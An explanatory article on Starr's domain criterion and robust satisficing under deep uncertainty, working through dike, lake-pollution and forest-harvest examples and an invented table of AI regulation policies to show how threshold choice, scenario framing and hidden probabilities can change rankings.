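# Starr's domain criterion and its use for choosing AI policy under deep uncertainty

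## The domain criterion and its two versions

The domain criterion is a rule for choosing between options when the likelihoods of the possible futures are unknown or disputed. Analysts who use it today score each option by the share of futures in which it performs well enough, and they prefer the option with the largest share. Planners apply this version to water supplies, flood defences and forests. The criterion is named after Martin K. Starr, an American management scientist who proposed an earlier version in the 1960s. His version ranked options by how often they came out best across different ways of assigning probabilities to the futures. Given the same figures, the two versions can favour different options.

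### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, which is a policy or design being compared. Each column is a scenario, one fully specified way the world could turn out (theorists usually say "state"). Each cell holds the payoff, a number for how well that option does in that scenario. In *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture for engineering students, Doss-Gollin (2026) compares three dike heights under three amounts of sea-level rise. The payoffs are net benefits in millions of dollars, calculated as the flood damage avoided minus the cost of building.

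| | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Medium dike | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| High dike | −2 | 3 | 8 |

If the planners knew the probability of each scenario, they could multiply each payoff by the probability of its scenario, add the results across each row, and build the dike with the highest total, which is called its expected value. Decision theorists call this decision under risk, and use the term decision under uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or meaningless.

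Deep uncertainty is a wider notion. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how much different outcomes matter, or how outside conditions may change. Disagreement alone is enough, so planners who have to listen to two experts with firm but different probabilities for the sea level in 2150 are deeply uncertain.

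By the 1950s decision theorists had several rules for choosing from such a table without known probabilities. Four of them come up throughout the literature on the domain criterion:

- Under maximin, the planner takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −6, 1 and −2, so the medium dike wins.
- Under maximax, the planner looks only at the best payoffs (9, 4 and 8) and builds the low dike.
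- Minimax regret works on regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best available option would have done there. The planner takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 14, 7 and 11, which again favours the medium dike.
- Under Laplace's rule, the planner treats all scenarios as equally likely and takes the highest average payoff. The averages are 1.67, 2.67 and 3.00, so the high dike wins.

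Every dike wins under at least one rule. Doss-Gollin explains that the rules disagree because the low dike does better than the high one if the sea rises a little and worse if it rises a lot. If one dike had been best in all three columns, all four rules would have picked it.

### Starr's original rule

Laplace's rule rests on the "principle of insufficient reason", which holds that a planner with no reason to think one scenario more likely than another should give them all the same probability. Starr applied this principle to whole assignments of probabilities instead of individual scenarios. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of decision rules for long-term policy, quotes his interpretation from a 1966 article, that there is "no more reason to assume any one configuration of probabilities than ...". With three scenarios, one configuration gives each a probability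 of one third, and another gives them 80, 15 and 5 per cent. A wholly ignorant planner has no reason to favour the first.

His procedure runs as follows.

1. Take every possible assignment of probabilities to the scenarios, that is, every set of numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1.
2. Give all these assignments equal weight.
3. Under each assignment, work out the expected value of every option and note which option has the highest.
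4. Measure the share of assignments under which each option comes first, and choose the option with the largest share.

There are infinitely many assignments, so "share" here means a share of an area or a volume. With three scenarios, the assignments form a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that one scenario will happen, the centre stands for Laplace's equal thirds, and a point close to a corner gives most of the probability to that corner's scenario. Each option has the highest expected value in some region of the triangle, which may be empty, and its share is that region's area divided by the triangle's area. Starr described the share as the probability that a randomly drawn assignment makes the option the best. With four scenarios the assignments form a solid figure, and with more they form a figure of higher dimension. Exact volumes soon become laborious to calculate, but a computer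 can estimate the shares by drawing assignments at random and counting how often each option is best.

Mogensen and Thorstad report that Starr preferred his criterion to Laplace's rule because a rule built on a single probability assignment is too sensitive to the assignment chosen. The dike table supports him, because the ranking of the high and medium dikes depends on probabilities more precise than anyone could defend. When each level of rise has a probability of one third, the high dike leads the medium one by 3.00 to 2.67. Moving 1/36 of the probability, just under three percentage points, from high rise to low rise makes the two dikes equal, and moving any more puts the medium dike ahead.

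Starr's rule still uses probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad stress that he relied openly on second-order probabilities, meaning probabilities of probabilities, and that he spread them evenly. His rule is also closer to Laplace's than it first appears. The average of all the assignments in the triangle is equal thirds, so a planner who averaged each dike's expected value over the whole triangle would get Laplace's figures. The rules differ because Starr recorded only which option is best under each assignment and ignored by how much.

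In a 1983 article, George Schneller and Georghios Sphicas discussed the rule's rationale, properties and usefulness, how much computation it needs, and the philosophy of decision behind it. They also compared it with maximin, minimax regret, Laplace's rule and Leonid Hurwicz's rule, under which the planner takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs.

Doss-Gollin does not apply Starr's original rule to the dikes. The calculation that follows is new and takes only the payoffs from the lecture. Write p, q and r for the probabilities of low, medium and high rise. The expected values are then:

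- low dike: 9p + 2q − 6r
- medium dike: 3p + 4q + r
- high dike: −2p + 3q + 8r

The borders between the regions are where two of these expected values are equal. The low and medium dikes are equal where 6p = 2q + 7r, the medium and high dikes where 5p + q = 7r, and the low and high dikes where 11p = q + 14r. All three lines pass through the point (21/44, 7/44, 16/44), or roughly 48, 16 and 36 per cent, where every dike has an expected value of about $2.4 million. From there one border runs to each side of the triangle, ending at (1/4, 3/4, 0), (0, 7/8, 1/8) and (14/25, 0, 11/25).

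Each region therefore has four corners, and a diagonal cuts it into two smaller triangles. Each smaller triangle's share of the whole triangle's area is the absolute value of the determinant of the 3×3 matrix of its corners' coordinates. For the medium dike, the corners are (0, 1, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0), the meeting point and (0, 7/8, 1/8). The two shares are 1/11 and 21/352, which add up to 53/352, or about 0.15. The same method gives 377/1100, or about 0.34, for the low dike and 4459/8800, or about 0.51, for the high dike.

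The high dike ranks first under Starr's original rule and the medium dike ranks last. Laplace's rule also ranks the high dike first but puts the medium dike second. The medium dike does badly under Starr's rule because it is seldom the best choice. It can be best only if medium rise has a probability of at least 7/44. That probability must be above 3/4 if the planners rule out high rise, and above 7/8 if they rule out low rise. The medium dike never loses money in any scenario, but this does not raise its score under Starr's rule.

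### The threshold version

The present-day rule judges options by that steadiness. It is based on satisficing, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for judging an option by whether it is good enough. Bordley and LiCalzi, citing Simon's 1955 article, describe the procedure as setting a target and then picking the first action that meets it. McPhail and colleagues place the domain criterion among the measures that build on Simon's 1956 paper, where he observed that people often look for a decision that meets their requirements rather than the best one possible.

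An analyst using the threshold version satisfices within each scenario, where an option either passes or fails, and then maximizes the number of passes. Doss-Gollin gives the formula:

D(a) = (1/n) × Σ 1[U(a, s) ≥ τ]

Here a is the option, s a scenario, n the number of scenarios and U(a, s) the payoff. The threshold τ (tau) is the lowest performance that counts as good enough. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds these values over all the scenarios. The result, the domain score, ranges from 0 (the option fails in every scenario) to 1 (it passes in every one). McPhail and colleagues explain that the criterion strictly concerns the volume of the part of the space of plausible futures in which an option meets the threshold. A factor such as sea-level rise can take any value within a range, so in practice analysts usually run a finite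 set of scenarios to represent that space and report the fraction in which the option passes.

The rule suits problems with a hard limit. Doss-Gollin mentions a levee that water must not overtop, a budget that a project must not exceed, and a species whose numbers must not fall below what it needs to survive. In the dike example, suppose a net benefit of at least $1 million is good enough. The low dike meets this threshold under low and medium rise, the high dike under medium and high rise, and the medium dike under all three. The medium dike therefore has a domain score of 1 and the other two score 2/3, so the medium dike ranks first, although it ranked last under Starr's original rule. With a threshold of $3 million it would tie with the high dike, and with a threshold of $4 million all three would tie.

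The threshold version differs from Starr's original rule in two ways. The analyst counts scenarios instead of probability assignments, and an option scores by being good enough instead of being the best. The two changes can be made separately. Mogensen and Thorstad cite a 2003 remark by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research organisation RAND, that an analyst can also look for acceptable performance across a set of plausible probability distributions. There are therefore four possible combinations, and the dike table is small enough to work out all of them. When the analyst counts probability assignments, "good enough" means an expected value of at least $1 million.

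| What the analyst counts | Low dike | Medium dike | High dike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments where the option is best (Starr's original rule) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Scenarios where the option is best | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Assignments where the option is good enough | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Scenarios where the option is good enough (threshold version) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The medium dike wins in both rows that use "good enough" and in neither of the rows that use "best". For these payoffs, switching from "best" to "good enough" therefore matters much more than switching from assignments to scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad make the same distinction in general terms. They class Starr's rule as robust optimizing and cite it to show that a concern for robustness does not require satisficing.

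### How Starr's name reached the threshold version

Counting acceptable outcomes has a separate origin in operational research. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, studied long-range plans made up of several investments spread over years. A plan that looks best on present knowledge may turn out to be less than good, so they focused on the early investments and what those leave open. In 1972 Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Gupta expressed this as a ratio. The robustness of a first decision is the number of acceptable long-run plans it leaves open, divided by the total number of acceptable long-run plans. For example, a firm might have ten acceptable final layouts for its factories. If building first at one site leaves six of them possible and building first at another leaves three, the robustness of the two decisions is 0.6 and 0.3.

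The three authors counted plans, so their ratio is not yet a domain score, but they used "acceptable" in a satisficing sense from the start. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, they noted that their ratio is equivalent to Laplace's rule for anyone who values each acceptable outcome at 1 and every other outcome at 0. The same is true of the threshold version, because if each payoff in the dike table is replaced by 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, Laplace's average along a row is the domain score. McPhail and colleagues likewise classify both rules as means over all scenarios, differing only in that the domain criterion first converts performance into pass or fail. The arithmetic of the rule now named after Starr is therefore closer to Laplace's rule, which he argued against, than to the rule he proposed.

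Starr's name seems to have entered the discussion through Robust Decision Making, RAND's method of testing options by computer across many scenarios. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, modelled a community that gains from adding pollution to a lake but does not know at what level the lake will tip, perhaps irreversibly, into eutrophication (an excess of nutrients that feeds algae and starves the water of oxygen). They compared maximizing expected utility and the precautionary principle with three robust approaches: satisficing over a wide range of futures, keeping options open (which resembles the 1972 ratio), and giving up some optimal performance for less sensitivity to assumptions. Similar strategies came out as most robust under all three. Mogensen and Thorstad report that Lempert and Collins, and Lempert again in 2019, presented robust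 satisficing as inspired by Starr's domain criterion.

Some later papers credit Starr with the threshold version itself, not just with inspiring it. McPhail and colleagues list a 1963 publication by Starr and an article by Schneller and Sphicas as its original references. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the same article for the rule about probability assignments. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) gives Starr's 1963 work as the sole source for a score that runs from 0 to 1 and depends on a threshold set by the decision-maker.

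The 1963 work is Starr's book *Product design and decision theory*, which appeared in a Prentice-Hall series on engineering design and which some papers date to 1962. Library catalogues list the book, but it is hard to obtain, so the account of the original rule above relies on the 1966 article, as Mogensen and Thorstad quote it, and on later papers. The book may contain something nearer to the threshold version, in which case Starr proposed two rules and the credit is fair. It seems more likely that the meaning of "domain" shifted. The word fits both Starr's regions in the space of probabilities and McPhail and colleagues' regions in the space of plausible futures, and both rules favour the option whose region has the larger volume. In an engineering paper today, "Starr's domain criterion" most probably means the threshold version, unless the paper goes on to discuss probability assignments.

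## How to score policies with scenarios and thresholds

A planner can score the dike table's nine cells by hand, but most policy problems involve many interacting uncertain factors, so analysts need a computer model to fill in the table. The usual procedure is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND researchers developed around the turn of the millennium. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), RDM analysts run the model under many different assumptions, rather than using models and data to describe one best-estimate future. They find out where each option fails and use the results to design better options.

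### Framing the decision and building a model

Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the options, the outcomes that matter and the factors nobody can predict. They then build a model that calculates how each option would perform for any values of those factors. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked when subsidies for energy-efficient technology are a useful addition to a carbon tax. The options were a tax, subsidies, or both. The model simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy, which in turn affected their later choices.

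Analysts can list the options themselves or have a computer search for them. A list is enough if only a few policies are politically possible, but it may leave out the best one, especially when goals conflict. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three kinds of search, which look for options that do well in one reference scenario, in any of several reference scenarios, or on robustness scores across a whole set of scenarios. The more weight the search gave to robustness, the more robust the resulting options were in later tests, and the worse they did in the reference scenarios. The paper favours several reference scenarios as a practical compromise that takes a reasonable amount of computing.

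The following example and its ratings are invented to show the method. A government is deciding how to regulate the most powerful AI systems. It could require developers to obtain a licence, impose transparency rules that require them to publish safety information, or rely on their voluntary commitments. It does not know whether AI capabilities will grow slowly or fast, whether the necessary computing power will stay concentrated in a few companies or spread more widely, or whether other governments will cooperate. Analysts rate each outcome from 0 to 100 for how well it serves the public.

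### Choosing the scenarios

Three factors with two values each give eight scenarios, and an analyst can examine them all. Twenty such factors would give more than a million, and a factor that can take any value in a range gives infinitely many. Analysts therefore narrow the possibilities and then sample from them.

Robalino and Lempert fixed well-known quantities, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), and gave each of the others a plausible range. They then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest. To make the results easier to interpret, they varied only the five factors that mattered most to the decision and held the others at their average values.

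Many analysts use Latin hypercube sampling instead. To draw 1,000 scenarios, they divide the range of every factor into 1,000 equal slices and use each slice exactly once, so that no part of any range goes untested. Bartholomew and Kwakkel say that analysts usually run between a few hundred and several million scenarios. If the model also includes random variation with known statistics, such as rainfall, analysts commonly run each scenario several times and record an average or another summary.

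The invented scenarios are discrete, so the analyst just counts passes. With continuous ranges, the share of sampled scenarios that pass is only an estimate of the domain score. For a simple random sample of n scenarios and a domain score D, the sampling error is about √(D(1 − D)/n). At a domain score of 0.9, this is 0.03 with 100 scenarios and just under 0.01 with 1,000. In a small sample, a difference of one or two hundredths between options may therefore be due to sampling error.

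### Setting thresholds and computing scores

The threshold can apply to an option's own performance or to its regret. A threshold on performance suits a requirement that doesn't depend on the alternatives, such as a legal limit on pollution. A threshold on regret suits comparisons across scenarios that differ greatly in difficulty, because an option can still pass in a harsh scenario if no alternative would have done much better.

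RDM researchers often score policies by regret. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who in 2003 defined a robust strategy as "one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Some analysts measure regret as a plain difference and others as a fraction of the best achievable performance. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small is small enough, so decision-makers presumably have to set that threshold themselves.

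Analysts can also use regret without a threshold. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests 100 climate policies in 100 differently structured models. It selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, and also tries selecting by smallest average regret. This avoids arguments over what is good enough but doesn't show how often a policy would be acceptable.

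If several outcomes matter, each needs its own threshold. The analyst can then report a separate domain score for each outcome, which makes trade-offs visible, or a joint score that counts a scenario only if the option meets every threshold in it. The joint score shows whether an option is affordable in some scenarios and safe in others but never both in the same scenario. It cannot be higher than the lowest separate score, and with dozens of thresholds it may be close to zero for every option.

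In the invented example there is one outcome, and the government decides that a rating of at least 60 is good enough.

| Growth | Computing power | Cooperation | Licensing | Transparency rules | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Concentrated | Yes | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Slow | Concentrated | No | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Slow | Diffuse | Yes | 45 | 70 | 80 |
| Slow | Diffuse | No | 40 | 65 | 65 |
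| Fast | Concentrated | Yes | 75 | 60 | 35 |
| Fast | Concentrated | No | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Fast | Diffuse | Yes | 45 | 50 | 15 |
| Fast | Diffuse | No | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| **Domain score (invented data)** | | | **0.5** | **0.625** | **0.5** |

Transparency rules pass in five of the eight scenarios, and the other two options each pass in four. In the bottom scenario, licensing scores only 20 and fails the absolute threshold, but it would pass a regret threshold. Its regret is zero because the other options score even lower.

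### Scenario discovery

Licensing and voluntary commitments have the same domain score but fail in different circumstances. Scenario discovery is the search for a few simple conditions that describe the scenarios in which an option fails. In a table this small, it can be done by eye:

- Licensing fails exactly where computing power is diffuse.
- Voluntary commitments fail exactly where growth is fast.
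- Transparency rules fail where growth is fast and either computing power is diffuse or cooperation is absent.

Analysts judge such a description by its coverage, density and interpretability. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description. Density is the share of scenarios fitting the description that are failures. For licensing, "diffuse computing power" has a coverage and a density of 1. For transparency rules, "fast growth" includes all three failures but also one success, so its coverage is 1 and its density is 0.75. "Fast growth and diffuse computing power" has a density of 1 but misses one failure, so its coverage is 2/3. Adding "or fast growth without cooperation" raises both figures to 1 but makes the description longer.

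With thousands of scenarios, analysts use an algorithm, most commonly the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) or the Classification and Regression Tree (CART). PRIM starts with a box that contains every scenario and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, so that failures make up a growing share of what is left. CART divides the scenarios with a series of yes-or-no questions. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density, but researchers have generally found PRIM more useful for policy because CART tends to need too many regions to be understandable.

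EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for open-source modelling software, applies PRIM to 882 model runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The algorithm trims about a tenth of the data at each step. It ends with a box of 45 runs, all cases of interest, so the density is 1. But the box contains only 45 of the 89 cases, a coverage of about 0.51, and takes six conditions to describe. An analyst could stop trimming earlier and accept a lower density to get a simpler box that covers more of the cases.

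### Revising the options

Once the analysts know why an option fails, they can try to repair it. In the invented table, transparency rules pass in all four slow-growth scenarios, and licensing passes in two of the four fast-growth ones. The government could begin with transparency rules and switch to licensing if growth proves fast. This combined option passes in six of the eight scenarios, for a domain score of 0.75, provided that the switch happens in time and costs nothing.

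Starting with voluntary commitments and switching to licensing would also score 0.75. But if the government never makes the switch, the domain score falls to 0.625 for the plan that starts with transparency rules and to 0.5 for the plan that starts with voluntary commitments. This is a reason to prefer transparency rules as the first stage, even though the two complete plans have the same domain score.

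No other combination of the three policies can do better than 0.75, because none of them reaches 60 when growth is fast and computing power is diffuse. To improve further, the government needs a new policy designed for those conditions. The analysts would add it to the list and repeat the process. Bartholomew and Kwakkel found in their tests that policies that adapt to new information were more robust, but adaptation did not remove what they call the "price of robustness", the performance an option gives up in particular scenarios to do well across many.

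Before finishing, RDM analysts also search beyond their sample of scenarios for cases in which the favoured option does badly. Any they find can lead to new options or a better sample.

### Trade-offs instead of a winner

The domain criterion ranks the options, but RDM does not require anyone to accept the ranking. Lempert and three co-authors wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" and that its purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. Mogensen and Thorstad accept this but note that RDM researchers also recommend robustness and satisficing as suitable standards under deep uncertainty. They interpret that recommendation as a claim about how people ought to choose.

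Analysts can bring probabilities back in at this stage. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) includes RDM among the approaches in which analysts identify troublesome scenarios before anyone assigns likelihoods. Robalino and Lempert found that adding subsidies to a tax could work better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and new technologies either became cheaper with scale or became better understood through use. They then mapped which policy was preferable at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with such effects. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may therefore still prefer the same policy.

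### Lempert and Collins's lake

Lempert and Collins tried out expected utility, precaution and their three robust approaches on a model village whose lake turns cloudy above an unknown concentration of phosphorus. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, sets out the model:

X(t+1) = 0.2·X(t) + b(t) + L(t), plus 0.25 if X(t) has reached the tipping point

X is the phosphorus concentration in a given year, b is the natural inflow (0.1 on average) and L is the pollution that the village adds. The extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles. The village gains one unit of utility for each unit of pollution and loses 10 units in every year that the lake is cloudy. It also loses a smaller amount whenever it has to cut its emissions.

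Each strategy consists of a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and a safety margin. The village revises its estimate of the tipping point as it observes the lake. In the course's version, the village's best estimate is 0.8, but the true value could be from 0.3 to 0.9. If the village trusts its estimate completely, Strategy A has the highest expected utility. It starts pollution at 0.31 and lets it rise by up to 0.027 a year.

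The lake starts at a concentration of 0.125. Under Strategy A, the equation gives an average of 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435 after one year. If the tipping point is really 0.3, the lake turns cloudy almost at once. Even if the village then stopped polluting, the concentration would settle at about (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, which is too high for the lake to recover.

Lempert and Collins compared Strategy A with six others, B to G. The course exercise recalculates A and the far more cautious G, which starts at about 0.01. The figures here come from the exercise, which does not fully reproduce the original results. A has a regret of 293 when the tipping point is 0.3, and G has a regret of only 8 when it is 0.9.

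One of the robust approaches trades some expected performance for less dependence on the estimate. The village minimizes a weighted average of two regrets:

V = z × (regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret in the worst case)

The weight z is the village's confidence in its estimate. At z = 1 the ranking matches the one under expected utility, and at z = 0 only the worst case counts. With the exercise's figures, A and G score equally when 293(1 − z) = 8z. The village should therefore prefer A to G only if it would give odds of at least about 37 to 1 that its estimate is right.

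Lempert and Collins took another approach, satisficing, and treated a regret of 12 or less as acceptable. In the exercise, A exceeds that limit if the tipping point is below 0.6, while G stays within it at all seven values tested, from 0.3 to 0.9. Their domain scores are 4/7 and 1. The village can calculate these scores without knowing the odds, but it must defend the choice of 12, which is described as arbitrary in the exercise.

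These two approaches and the third, keeping options open, favoured similar strategies, probably in part because the loss from one cloudy year in the model far exceeds the benefit a year of pollution can bring. Lempert and Collins concluded that the robust approaches capture the spirit of the precautionary principle and address some of its shortcomings. They also thought robust strategies may be preferable to optimum ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and the options are varied enough. The range of options matters because a village that could choose only between A and G would have to risk its lake or give up most of its development.

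### A year's harvest in a Swedish forest

Babooshka Shavazipour and Lovisa Engberg Sundström apply the domain criterion by name in *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization*. They planned a year of logging in 250 stands, or blocks of trees, covering about 433 hectares of southern Sweden. Sawmills and other buyers lose money if they receive too much or too little wood, so the plan had to match demand for pine, spruce and deciduous wood in each of twelve months, which made 36 objectives. The 750 uncertain factors were the volumes of each kind of wood in each stand.

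The researchers generated 109 candidate plans by computer and tested each in 1,000 scenarios. Three scenarios set all the volumes at their low, middle or high values, and the other 997 drew every volume at random from its range. An experienced forest planner then chose the thresholds, which allowed deliveries to differ from demand by up to 30 per cent for pine and deciduous wood and 20 per cent for spruce. Each plan received 36 domain scores, one for each kind of wood in each month.

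The planner first asked for scores of at least 0.95 throughout the first three months, since later months are easier to reschedule. Only plan 102 qualified, and its scores for deciduous wood fell to 0.29 in the sixth month and 0.32 in the tenth. The planner then lowered the requirement to 0.90, which let in eleven plans, and added minimum scores of 0.60 for the second quarter and 0.50 for the rest of the year. Three plans remained:

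- Plan 104 scored above 0.87 throughout the first half of the year but fell to 0.53 for deciduous wood.
- Plan 29 never scored below 0.65.
- Plan 25 scored 1 for spruce, the main crop, in every month except the ninth, when it scored 0.996. It was weaker on pine and deciduous wood late in the year.

A planner who cared most about the lowest score would have chosen plan 29. The planner in this case chose plan 25 because it spread the work more evenly over the year. Plan 29 had only 11 stands due for harvest in the tenth month, and plan 104 had only 8 in the eleventh. Rain and cold can make forest roads impassable at that time of year, and a crew with few stands on its schedule has little else to cut if it can't reach one of them.

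Road access was not in the model, so no domain score could reflect it. The scores reduced 109 plans to three, and the planner used professional knowledge to choose among them. The planner also said that seeing the range of possible results beforehand helped to avoid overly optimistic thresholds. The trial involved one planner and simulated forest data, so it is evidence that a practitioner can use the method, but not that the method leads to better harvests.

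## When the score misleads and how to check it

A domain score can mislead even when the model, unlike the forest planner's, leaves out nothing important. The score depends on the threshold, the scenarios the analyst includes and sometimes the options being compared, and it doesn't measure how badly an option fails. The small, invented table of AI policies shows all four problems.

### The threshold can decide the winner

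Transparency rules had the highest domain score when the government treated a rating of 60 as good enough. Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Licensing | Transparency rules | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 60 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 65 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

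Licensing ranks first at a threshold of 20 because it is the only policy that never rates below 20. Voluntary commitments rank first at 75 because they do very well when growth is slow, and at that threshold failing under fast growth puts them at little disadvantage to the other two policies.

The same pattern holds for any table. If the threshold equals the best of the worst-case payoffs, only the option that wins under maximin can score 1. If it equals the highest payoff in the table, only the option that wins under maximax can score above 0. McPhail and colleagues also note that the criterion can range from bold to cautious depending on the threshold, but they associate a high threshold with strong risk aversion. A high threshold does make every option look less robust, but using it to choose between options can favour the gamble, as it does here.

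The remedy is to report the scores over a range of thresholds. Transparency rules score highest at every threshold above 20 and up to 70, though sometimes tied with one or both of the other policies. Between 45 and 60 there are no ties, so officials who disagree about where in that range "good enough" begins can still agree on the policy.

Averaging the scores over all thresholds does not avoid the choice, because it applies Laplace's rule again, with its equal probabilities. The average over every threshold from 0 to 100 is the policy's mean rating divided by 100, which is 0.53 for licensing, 0.56 for transparency rules and 0.48 for voluntary commitments.

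### The probabilities inside the count

The domain score also gives all scenarios equal probability when there is only one threshold, because it is Laplace's average with each pass counted as 1 and each fail as 0. An analyst who counts passes therefore ranks policies the same way as someone who thinks all the scenarios are equally likely and cares only about whether a policy passes.

The number of scenarios depends partly on how the analysts describe them. Suppose they split each of the two scenarios with fast growth and concentrated computing power into three, according to whether one, two or three companies control most of the computing power. The ratings stay the same, but there are now twelve scenarios. Licensing passes in eight and transparency rules pass in seven, so licensing wins. The analysts have learned nothing new about the policies, but they have raised the weight of fast growth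 with concentrated computing power from a quarter to a half.

Sampling from continuous ranges has the same effect. Doss-Gollin describes a dike that scores 0.70 when the analyst draws 1,000 values of sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres, and 0.90 when the draws cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. Sampling evenly isn't neutral either, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose AI capabilities double every one to five years. If analysts sample the doubling time evenly, 25 per cent of their scenarios have a doubling time under two years, compared with 62.5 per cent if they sample the number of doublings per year evenly.

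Mogensen and Thorstad turn this into an objection to robust satisficing, the norm of choosing an option that is good enough across a wide range of possibilities. The norm is attractive because the policy that looks best under one person's best guess may be terrible under many other guesses that fit the evidence. But to say "many" or "most", an analyst has to measure how large a set of guesses is, and that measure looks like the second-order probabilities that Starr used openly. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that such probabilities collapse into ordinary ones. For example, someone who thinks the right probability of fast growth is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent must in effect think fast growth 40 per cent likely. If so, the analyst cannot consistently say that the evidence supports no single probability.

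Mogensen and Thorstad also suggest a possible reply. A measure is a probability only if it covers a set of possibilities of which exactly one is real. Philosophers such as James M. Joyce hold that when evidence is vague, the rational response is an equally vague opinion, represented by a whole set of probability assignments. On this view, no single assignment in the set is the correct one, so the share of the set that favours a policy is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, partly because researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one.

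The reply works less well for the threshold version, in which analysts count scenarios. Exactly one scenario will turn out to be true, so equal weights on scenarios are hard to tell apart from equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to evade in this version.

A supporter of RDM can accept all this, on the view that the method is meant to stop planners from making large changes based on highly speculative estimates, not to avoid probabilities altogether. A rough count over many scenarios may still guard against such changes better than a precise forecast. Doss-Gollin describes an older dispute on the same point. Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger argued in 2000 that analysis based on prediction breaks down under deep uncertainty, and Stephen Schneider replied in 2002 that nobody can set priorities among risks without probabilities. Both sides could accept a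 domain score if its weights are stated, since readers could then replace them.

One way to check the score is to work out which probabilities would reverse the choice. At a threshold of 60, transparency rules pass wherever voluntary commitments pass and in one more scenario, so no set of probabilities can put voluntary commitments ahead. Licensing and transparency rules differ in only three scenarios. Licensing passes and transparency rules fail when growth is fast, computing power is concentrated and governments do not cooperate. The reverse is true in the two scenarios with slow growth and diffuse computing power. Licensing is therefore more likely to pass than transparency rules only if the first scenario is more likely than the other two combined.

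Licensing can take the lead without extreme beliefs. If the three factors are independent and cooperation is as likely as not, licensing leads once fast growth and concentrated computing power each have a probability above about 59 per cent. The government can then debate whether the probabilities are that high, which is easier than debating the difference between scores of 0.625 and 0.5.

Another check is to recalculate the results under several probability distributions. Doss-Gollin and Keller (2023), in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, did this for a hypothetical house in Norfolk, Virginia, whose owner could raise it above future floods. They took simulations from four models of sea-level rise under four emissions pathways and reweighted them to match each of three distributions for the rise by 2100 (slow, rapid and uncertain).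 Raising the house by about six feet returned roughly 1.25 times its cost under the rapid distribution, 0.7 times under the slow one, and close to its cost under the uncertain one. Whether raising the house pays off therefore depends on the weights, which a single score based on equal weights would not show.

### Near misses and disasters count the same

Transparency rules rate only 10 when growth is fast, computing power is diffuse and governments do not cooperate. If the true rating were −1,000, their average rating would drop from 56 to −70. Their domain score would remain 0.625, and they would still rank first, because the score ignores how badly a policy fails.

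The score also doesn't measure how far an option exceeds the threshold. Doss-Gollin repeats a warning from Nicholas Matalas and Myron Fiering's 1977 chapter on planning water systems. A design that yields 2 in every scenario has a perfect domain score for any threshold up to 2, but it may not be the best choice in any of them.

Whether a pass-or-fail count is enough depends on the problem. It is enough for a hard limit, such as a fixed budget for restoring a stream. For planners who also want the greatest ecological benefit from that budget, McPhail and colleagues suggest a measure that uses the size of the benefit. Few outcomes of AI policy divide clearly into success and failure, so a pass-or-fail count will usually leave out something important.

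The analyst can set a floor that an option's rating must meet in every scenario, then rank the remaining options by domain score. With a floor of 0, discovering the −1,000 rating would rule out transparency rules. But the floor is another threshold, and where it is set can decide which option wins. On the original ratings, a floor of 20 leaves only licensing, whereas with a floor of 10 transparency rules stay in and win. A floor also means that a single scenario can rule out an option, however unlikely that scenario is.

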